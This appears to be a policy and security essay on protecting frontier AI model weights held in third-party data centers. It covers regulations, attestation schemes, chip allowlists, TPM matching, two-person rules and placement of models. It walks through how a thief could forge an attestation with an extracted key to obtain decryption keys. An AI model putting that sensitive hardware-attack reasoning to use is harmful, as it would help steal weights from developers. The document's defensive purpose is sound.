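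Some newer laws address developers directly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The EU requires the developer of a model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. That duty comes closest to covering a rented server, since the infrastructure may well belong to a partner. But it binds the developer, not the operator, and "adequate" is open to interpretation.

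### The search for a common standard

Existing data center ratings mostly measure resilience rather than protection against tampering. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes a Telecommunications Industry Association system that sorts data centers into four tiers by their design. Physical security is one factor, but the top tier identifies the most resilient sites, and these can still employ a dishonest technician. Lee proposes a security framework with six layers, including physical access and geopolitics.

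IAPS wants governments to develop a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against the most capable states. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the work in the United States, together with defense and intelligence agencies. Governments could then make the standard a condition of contracts and chip exports, and operators could use it to reassure insurers and customers. IAPS expects that companies would otherwise spend too little on security, because they don't suffer all the harm a stolen model does to society. This argument is stronger for a host, which loses less from a theft than the developer does.

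NIST has begun laying the groundwork for guidelines on AI data center security. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which was open for comment until September 25, examines threats to the computers, networks and storage in an AI data center. Private companies may use the draft voluntarily. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Those areas include nearly everyone who could fit an interposer, so the work more relevant to physical tampering has yet to appear.

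The draft recognizes the problem of divided control. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want protection from both. They recommend confidential computing as one remedy and say it isolates data even from data center operators. This overstates the protection, since today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) aren't designed to stop an operator with an interposer.

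The SL5 Task Force, an industry group that Thiergart co-leads, is working on level 5 security, the highest level on RAND's scale. In May 2025 it had about 40 members and wanted to give American developers the option of that level within three years. Thiergart argued that the government's usual methods would suit developers poorly because security clearances take too long, many of the engineers aren't US citizens, and there isn't time to move the supply chain to the United States.

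Those objections are convincing when applied to researchers but weaker when applied to the people who open servers, because an operator could limit server room access to a small, well-screened team without moving any engineers or slowing their research.

The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for data center standards that fit particular uses, protect productivity and can change over time. In their work on protecting research methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that defending against highly capable states could require isolated facilities and intensive vetting, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

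### Who checks

Anthropic promises two kinds of outside review, but its policy doesn't require either group of reviewers to visit a partner's server rooms. About once a year, a third party assesses whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Outside experts must also review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and important information has been redacted from it. They judge the report's reasoning and publish their comments.

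RAND recommends that developers test much more. At level 3, it calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding to look for ways in, including ways an insider could use, and for tests of the building's physical security. Level 4 adds FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold its unclassified data. Independent assessors check compliance, so it is one of the few items on RAND's lists that a developer needn't take on trust. However, an authorization covers particular services and locations, so a developer would have to confirm that it includes the hall where its servers are.

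Guo and Tomlinson suggest building data centers that can produce compliance results continuously. That would help monitor logins, software versions and doors, but a door sensor can't record what a technician does inside.

Security failures can also go unreported. According to IAPS, most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents, and OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. IAPS wants companies and governments to share information about near misses as well as successful attacks. Without such a system, an operator that catches a technician with an interposer could quietly dismiss him, and the developer might never find out unless its contract with the operator requires disclosure.

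## Can a developer check who holds its servers, and limit what they can do?

Before releasing the key to its model weights, a developer can check the processor's identity and refuse any that isn't on a list of known machines. This stops an attacker who works on a server at home, but not an operator that tampers with a listed server under a government order. To limit such an operator, the developer has to station its own staff in the data center or avoid putting its best models there.

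### What an attestation leaves out

An ordinary attestation identifies the processor and the code but not the building the server is in. Google's startup firmware doesn't reveal the location either. Google publishes the firmware, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone could run it on a suitable server in a basement.

The attestation does identify a particular chip, though. Intel puts a chip ID in the certificate that backs each processor's attestations, and AMD puts one in the attestation itself. But the verifier has no trustworthy record of who has that chip. Rezabek and colleagues suggested in 2025 that cloud companies publish the IDs of their processors.

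### WhatsApp's list of known machines

Meta already uses something like this to protect WhatsApp messages that its AI features process, for example to summarize them. These features run on AMD servers with TEEs, and a user's phone checks the server's attestation before it sends anything. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 problems, eight of them high severity. One was that nothing tied the attestation to Meta's own machines, so an attacker with a genuine AMD server could have passed it off as one of Meta's.

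Meta then added controls on which processors the system trusts, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Meta also records the identities of approved machines in a log that Cloudflare maintains. Researchers can inspect the log, which makes it harder for Meta to add a machine secretly. However, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the log as a simple one without the cryptographic structure that would expose later changes. Readers of the log therefore have to trust Cloudflare.

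A developer's key server could check a list in the same way before it releases the key to the weights. Meta also sends requests through an outside relay so that an insider can't steer a chosen user to a tampered server. That defense would help much less against someone stealing the weights, because every server running the model has them and the thief doesn't need a particular one.

A list of approved machines also has to come with a check that each attestation is new. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestations originally contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have copied its attestation and connection keys and reused them indefinitely. A list wouldn't have prevented this, because the attestation would have come from an approved machine. Meta fixed the problem by including a random number from each connection.

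### A forged request, with and without a list

Suppose an attacker buys an Intel server and uses an interposer at home to extract its attestation key. He also has a complete copy of a developer's encrypted weights, from a drive that a contractor sold him. He asks the developer's key server, which he can reach over the internet, for the decryption key.

Without a list, the key server sends the attacker a random number, and he includes it in a forged attestation along with the fingerprint of the code that the developer expects. The number and fingerprint both match, and Intel's certificates show a genuine processor with current firmware, so the key server releases the key and the attacker decrypts the model.

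With a list, the key server also reads the chip ID in Intel's certificate. The attacker can write anything in the attestation, but he can't alter the certificate, which ties the stolen key to his own chip. That chip isn't on the list, so the key server refuses. He could attach a certificate the operator has published for one of its servers, but then the two chip IDs would differ.

But if a technician extracted the key from a listed server during a repair, every check passes, including the check against the list. The developer can make this harder by taking a server off the list before each repair and adding it back only after someone has reset its attestation identity. The developer's key server can also refuse a second request from a chip whose server is already running, so the thief would have to wait for that server to restart.

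### Who signs for the machines?

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets a server's operator vouch that it owns the server. According to Flashbots, the operator first records the permanent ID of every processor it buys. When a server first starts, it generates a second ID that will appear in its attestations, and Intel signs a document linking the two IDs. The operator then signs a statement that the server with this second ID belongs to it. A verifier compares the ID in the attestation with the one in the operator's statement.

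*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft standard that defines the format. The company that signs a statement doesn't have to be the owner, and each verifier must decide which signers to trust. Intel offers free software for creating and checking the statements, but the draft names no operator that uses it. According to the essay on physical integrity, operators were likely to hold back until Intel builds the endorsement into the attestation itself.

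Intel's software makes an endorsement valid for five years by default, which is far too long for a server that technicians may open several times. The draft recommends shorter periods because it provides no way to cancel a single endorsement early. Flashbots warns that a thief could restart a stolen server elsewhere and it would still pass as a cloud machine until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its records. Resetting the server before it leaves the building prevents this by giving it a new ID that no old endorsement matches.

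*TEE Anchor*, which the Japanese company Acompany published in September 2026, works in much the same way but covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organization reads a server's chip ID, signs a certificate for it and can revoke that certificate at any time. The system is still a prototype, and in tests the extra check took about five milliseconds.

TEE Anchor's most useful feature for a developer is that any organization can sign for machines. A developer could send its own employee to read the chip IDs as the servers go into the racks, and then sign for only those machines. The operator couldn't add a server to that list. But the employee would know only where each server was that day, and TEE Anchor isn't designed to protect an approved machine from someone who can physically reach it.

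The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mostly blockchain companies, sends witnesses to confirm that a provider has a given machine. Developers then rely less on the provider's word, but someone has to check each processor, which would be slow in a cluster with tens of thousands of them.

Some clouds have their own ways to show that a server is theirs. Microsoft's Azure supplies certificates showing that a protected virtual machine runs in its cloud, and AMD can give registered cloud companies attestation keys that identify the company. When the essay on physical integrity appeared in 2026, Google had no such signed statement for its TEEs, although it was reportedly working on one. A developer that uses several clouds would have to support a different check for each, or persuade them all to adopt the same one.

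### Matching two statements from one server

Data Center Execution Assurance, the scheme in *Proof of Cloud*, relies on a second security component. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that records which software a server started with and signs that record. The operator certifies the TPM, so its signature identifies the operator. The processor's attestation, by contrast, traces back to Intel. The scheme tries to establish that both statements come from the same server:

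1. As the server starts, the TPM records fingerprints of its firmware and hypervisor. The TPM's signing key works only if these are the approved versions.
2. The protected virtual machine includes a fingerprint of that signing key in its own attestation.
3. The verifier sends a random number, which both statements have to contain.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, compares the two records of the startup software, and confirms that the key named in the attestation is the one that signed the TPM's statement.

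The scheme is meant to catch an attacker who runs the virtual machine on his own server and forwards the TPM's part of the exchange to a real cloud server. But the paper's security proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, and a thief with a stolen attestation key can. The thief might rent a server from the same operator, get a genuine TPM statement from it and forge a matching attestation. So the developer would also need to check the chip ID against a list.

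Unlike a list, the scheme also checks the host's software when a customer rents a whole server. The TEE.fail attack required modifying the host's kernel, so a technician and an administrator working together to repeat it would have to make that change without the TPM recording it. In an ordinary managed cloud, the provider runs the TPM as software, so the guarantee depends on the provider's good conduct.

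The researchers have built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors, but AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the records the method needs. *TEE Anchor* criticizes the method as slow because a TPM takes 0.3 to 0.55 seconds to produce a statement. That delay hardly matters for key release, which happens only when a server starts.

| Scheme | What it proves | Whom the developer must trust | In use? |
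|---|---|---|---|
| List of processor IDs | The chip is on the list | Whoever keeps the list | Yes, at Meta for WhatsApp |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The named owner had the server when it signed | The signer, and its records of repairs and sales | Tools available |
| TEE Anchor | An organization has approved this chip | That organization, possibly the developer itself | Prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The TEE and a certified TPM are in one server | The operator, for the building and the TPM certificates | Prototype |

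The chipmaker also has to be trustworthy in all four cases.

### An operator that tells the truth

An operator under a government order can pass all of these checks without lying. The server belongs to the operator, is in its data center and has an approved chip, even while a technician fits an interposer. If the operator is willing to lie, it can also endorse a server in a government laboratory, or move an endorsed server there without resetting it. Flashbots acknowledges this second possibility.

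Using more operators doesn't help. The essay on physical integrity explains that several operators running the same program can expose a tampered one, because its answers will differ. For secrets the effect is the opposite, since every operator that holds a copy is another place to steal it. If each site had a 2 percent chance per year of losing the weights, independently of the others, ten sites would have a

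1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent

chance of at least one theft per year.

Encryption that changes every time the processor writes to memory would defeat interposers that only read memory traffic, but it would require new processors. Until those are available, the developer has to limit who can physically access the servers it already uses.

### Cages, pairs and seals

In a shared building, a developer can put its racks in a locked cage and have its own technicians do the repairs. That keeps out neighboring tenants, remote hands and most of the operator's staff. The developer's technicians could still take a bribe, but the developer chooses and screens them. The operator will usually want a way in for fires and leaks, so the developer also needs cameras that send footage to another site. The operator could disconnect the cameras, but the developer would notice.

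This arrangement works best when the developer owns or leases the servers, as Anthropic does in its Anthropic Direct program. At Abilene, OpenAI would have to persuade Oracle to let OpenAI's staff repair Oracle's machines. Leasing the servers also lets the developer prevent the building operator from controlling the host software.

A two-person rule means that nobody opens a server alone. If one technician in 100 would take a bribe, the chance that two chosen at random both would is one in 10,000. Technicians who pick their own partners weaken that protection, so a manager should assign the pairs. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 40 openings a day, and an hour for each, the rule would take

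40 × 2 × 365 = 29,200 hours

of work a year, or about 16 full-time jobs. Half of those people would be doing the repairs anyway. For a cluster worth billions of dollars, the extra cost is very small.

Two employees of the same operator offer no protection if their employer is under orders. Pairing one employee of the operator with one of the developer is much better, because the operator would have to remove the developer's employee before tampering with anything. A government could still pressure or detain that employee, or send officers in at night. But the visit would be harder to keep secret, and most of the orders that could reach a data center depend on secrecy.

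Numbered seals on a server's case can show that someone has opened it. They are only as reliable as the records of their numbers, and every repair requires breaking and replacing them. If the operator's staff hold the spare seals, the seals prove little. Many servers also have a switch that detects when the case opens, but it often reports to the management controller, which the host's administrator can access.

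The key server can act as a more dependable alarm. If someone shuts down a server to fit an interposer, the server has to request the key again when it restarts. A developer could refuse that request until it has an explanation and, if the explanation is weak, until one of its own staff has looked under the memory modules. After a power cut, though, thousands of servers would request keys at once, and the developer would be under pressure to approve them all.

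Spare parts need the same care as servers. A developer can buy memory modules itself, keep them in its own locked store, and open a random sample for inspection. It can also refuse parts supplied by the data center operator or a repair contractor. These steps protect against tampering by suppliers and shippers, though an altered chip that looks normal could pass inspection. Any server returning from an outside workshop should be treated as a new machine, with a fresh inspection and a new identity.

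### How Apple inspects its servers

Apple goes further than most companies with the servers that handle AI requests from its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals each server and activates a tamper switch. Its staff check the servers again at the data center, where several teams compare records from separate sources while an outside observer watches. A server gets a certificate only after these checks, and Apple's devices send nothing to a server without one. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a public report on internal controls, covers the system that admits the servers.

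This is strong protection against altered shipments, and a technician who opened a server later would risk setting off the switch. But Apple designs the servers and decides who can reach them, which a developer renting from a cloud company can't do. Apple's system also protects users' data, rather than preventing a host from stealing model weights.

Apple's newer arrangement is closer to a frontier developer's position. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of Apple's AI now runs in Google's data centers, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, and the company can add entries but not erase them. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestations that trace back to at least two independent vendors, so stealing Intel's attestation key alone would not be enough to pass the check.

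Google makes Titan, one of the security chips involved, and also runs the building. If Titan is one of the two sources Apple relies on, an order to Google could cover both that source and the physical server. Apple's staff inspect Apple's own servers, but the announcement doesn't describe them inspecting Google's. Apple also said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

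### Deciding which weights go where

A developer can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack. It can encrypt each site's copy of the model with a different key, so that a key stolen in one country won't open a file stolen in another. It can also set the key server to release a key only to machines listed for that site, and only over its private network. Neither step stops an operator who is compelled to help an attacker at its own site, because the operator already has the right file and the right machines.

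Keeping the strongest models out of a country works against every attacker there, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Users in that country can still reach the model over the network. Light takes about 0.1 seconds to travel 10,000 kilometers and back through optical fiber. Real routes take longer, but the delay is small next to the several seconds a long answer takes, though it matters more for voice conversations. Some customers and governments insist that their data stay in the country, and they would have to accept a weaker model or go without.

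Wherever a developer stores its weights, the governments there have powers of their own. An American developer that keeps its best model in the United States avoids the Emirati security service but is still subject to American surveillance orders. It also relies on American courts, which it knows better and can use more easily.

As a compromise, a developer can send a smaller or older model abroad, which gives local users fast service and makes a theft less valuable. But a smaller file is easier to smuggle out. At 10 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, a thief could copy a 100-gigabyte model over the network in ten days. Users' conversations also remain exposed, and a host government may want those more than the weights.

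The table compares the measures, assuming the developer carries them out properly.

| Measure | Attacker with his own server | Technician, alone or with an administrator | Intruder or neighboring tenant | Supplier or shipper | Compelled operator or host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List or endorsement of chips | Stops him | Fails if the key comes from a listed server | Stops use of their own servers | Works if someone resets the server on arrival | Fails |
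| Data Center Execution Assurance | Needs a list as well if he can forge attestations | May reveal altered host software | Little effect | Little effect | Fails |
| Cage with the developer's staff | No effect | Stops the operator's technicians | Stops most | No effect | Makes entry harder to hide |
| Pairs from two companies | No effect | Stops a technician acting alone | No effect | No effect | Makes tampering harder to hide |
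| Seals and restart checks | No effect | May reveal the opening | May reveal the opening | Seals may reveal the opening | Works only if the developer does the checking |
| Own spare parts and inspections | No effect | Can find a device left behind | Can find a device left behind | Stops many altered parts | Works only if inspectors can get in |
| Strongest models kept elsewhere | Leaves him fewer places to get the file | Protects them | Protects them | Protects them | Protects them from that operator and state |
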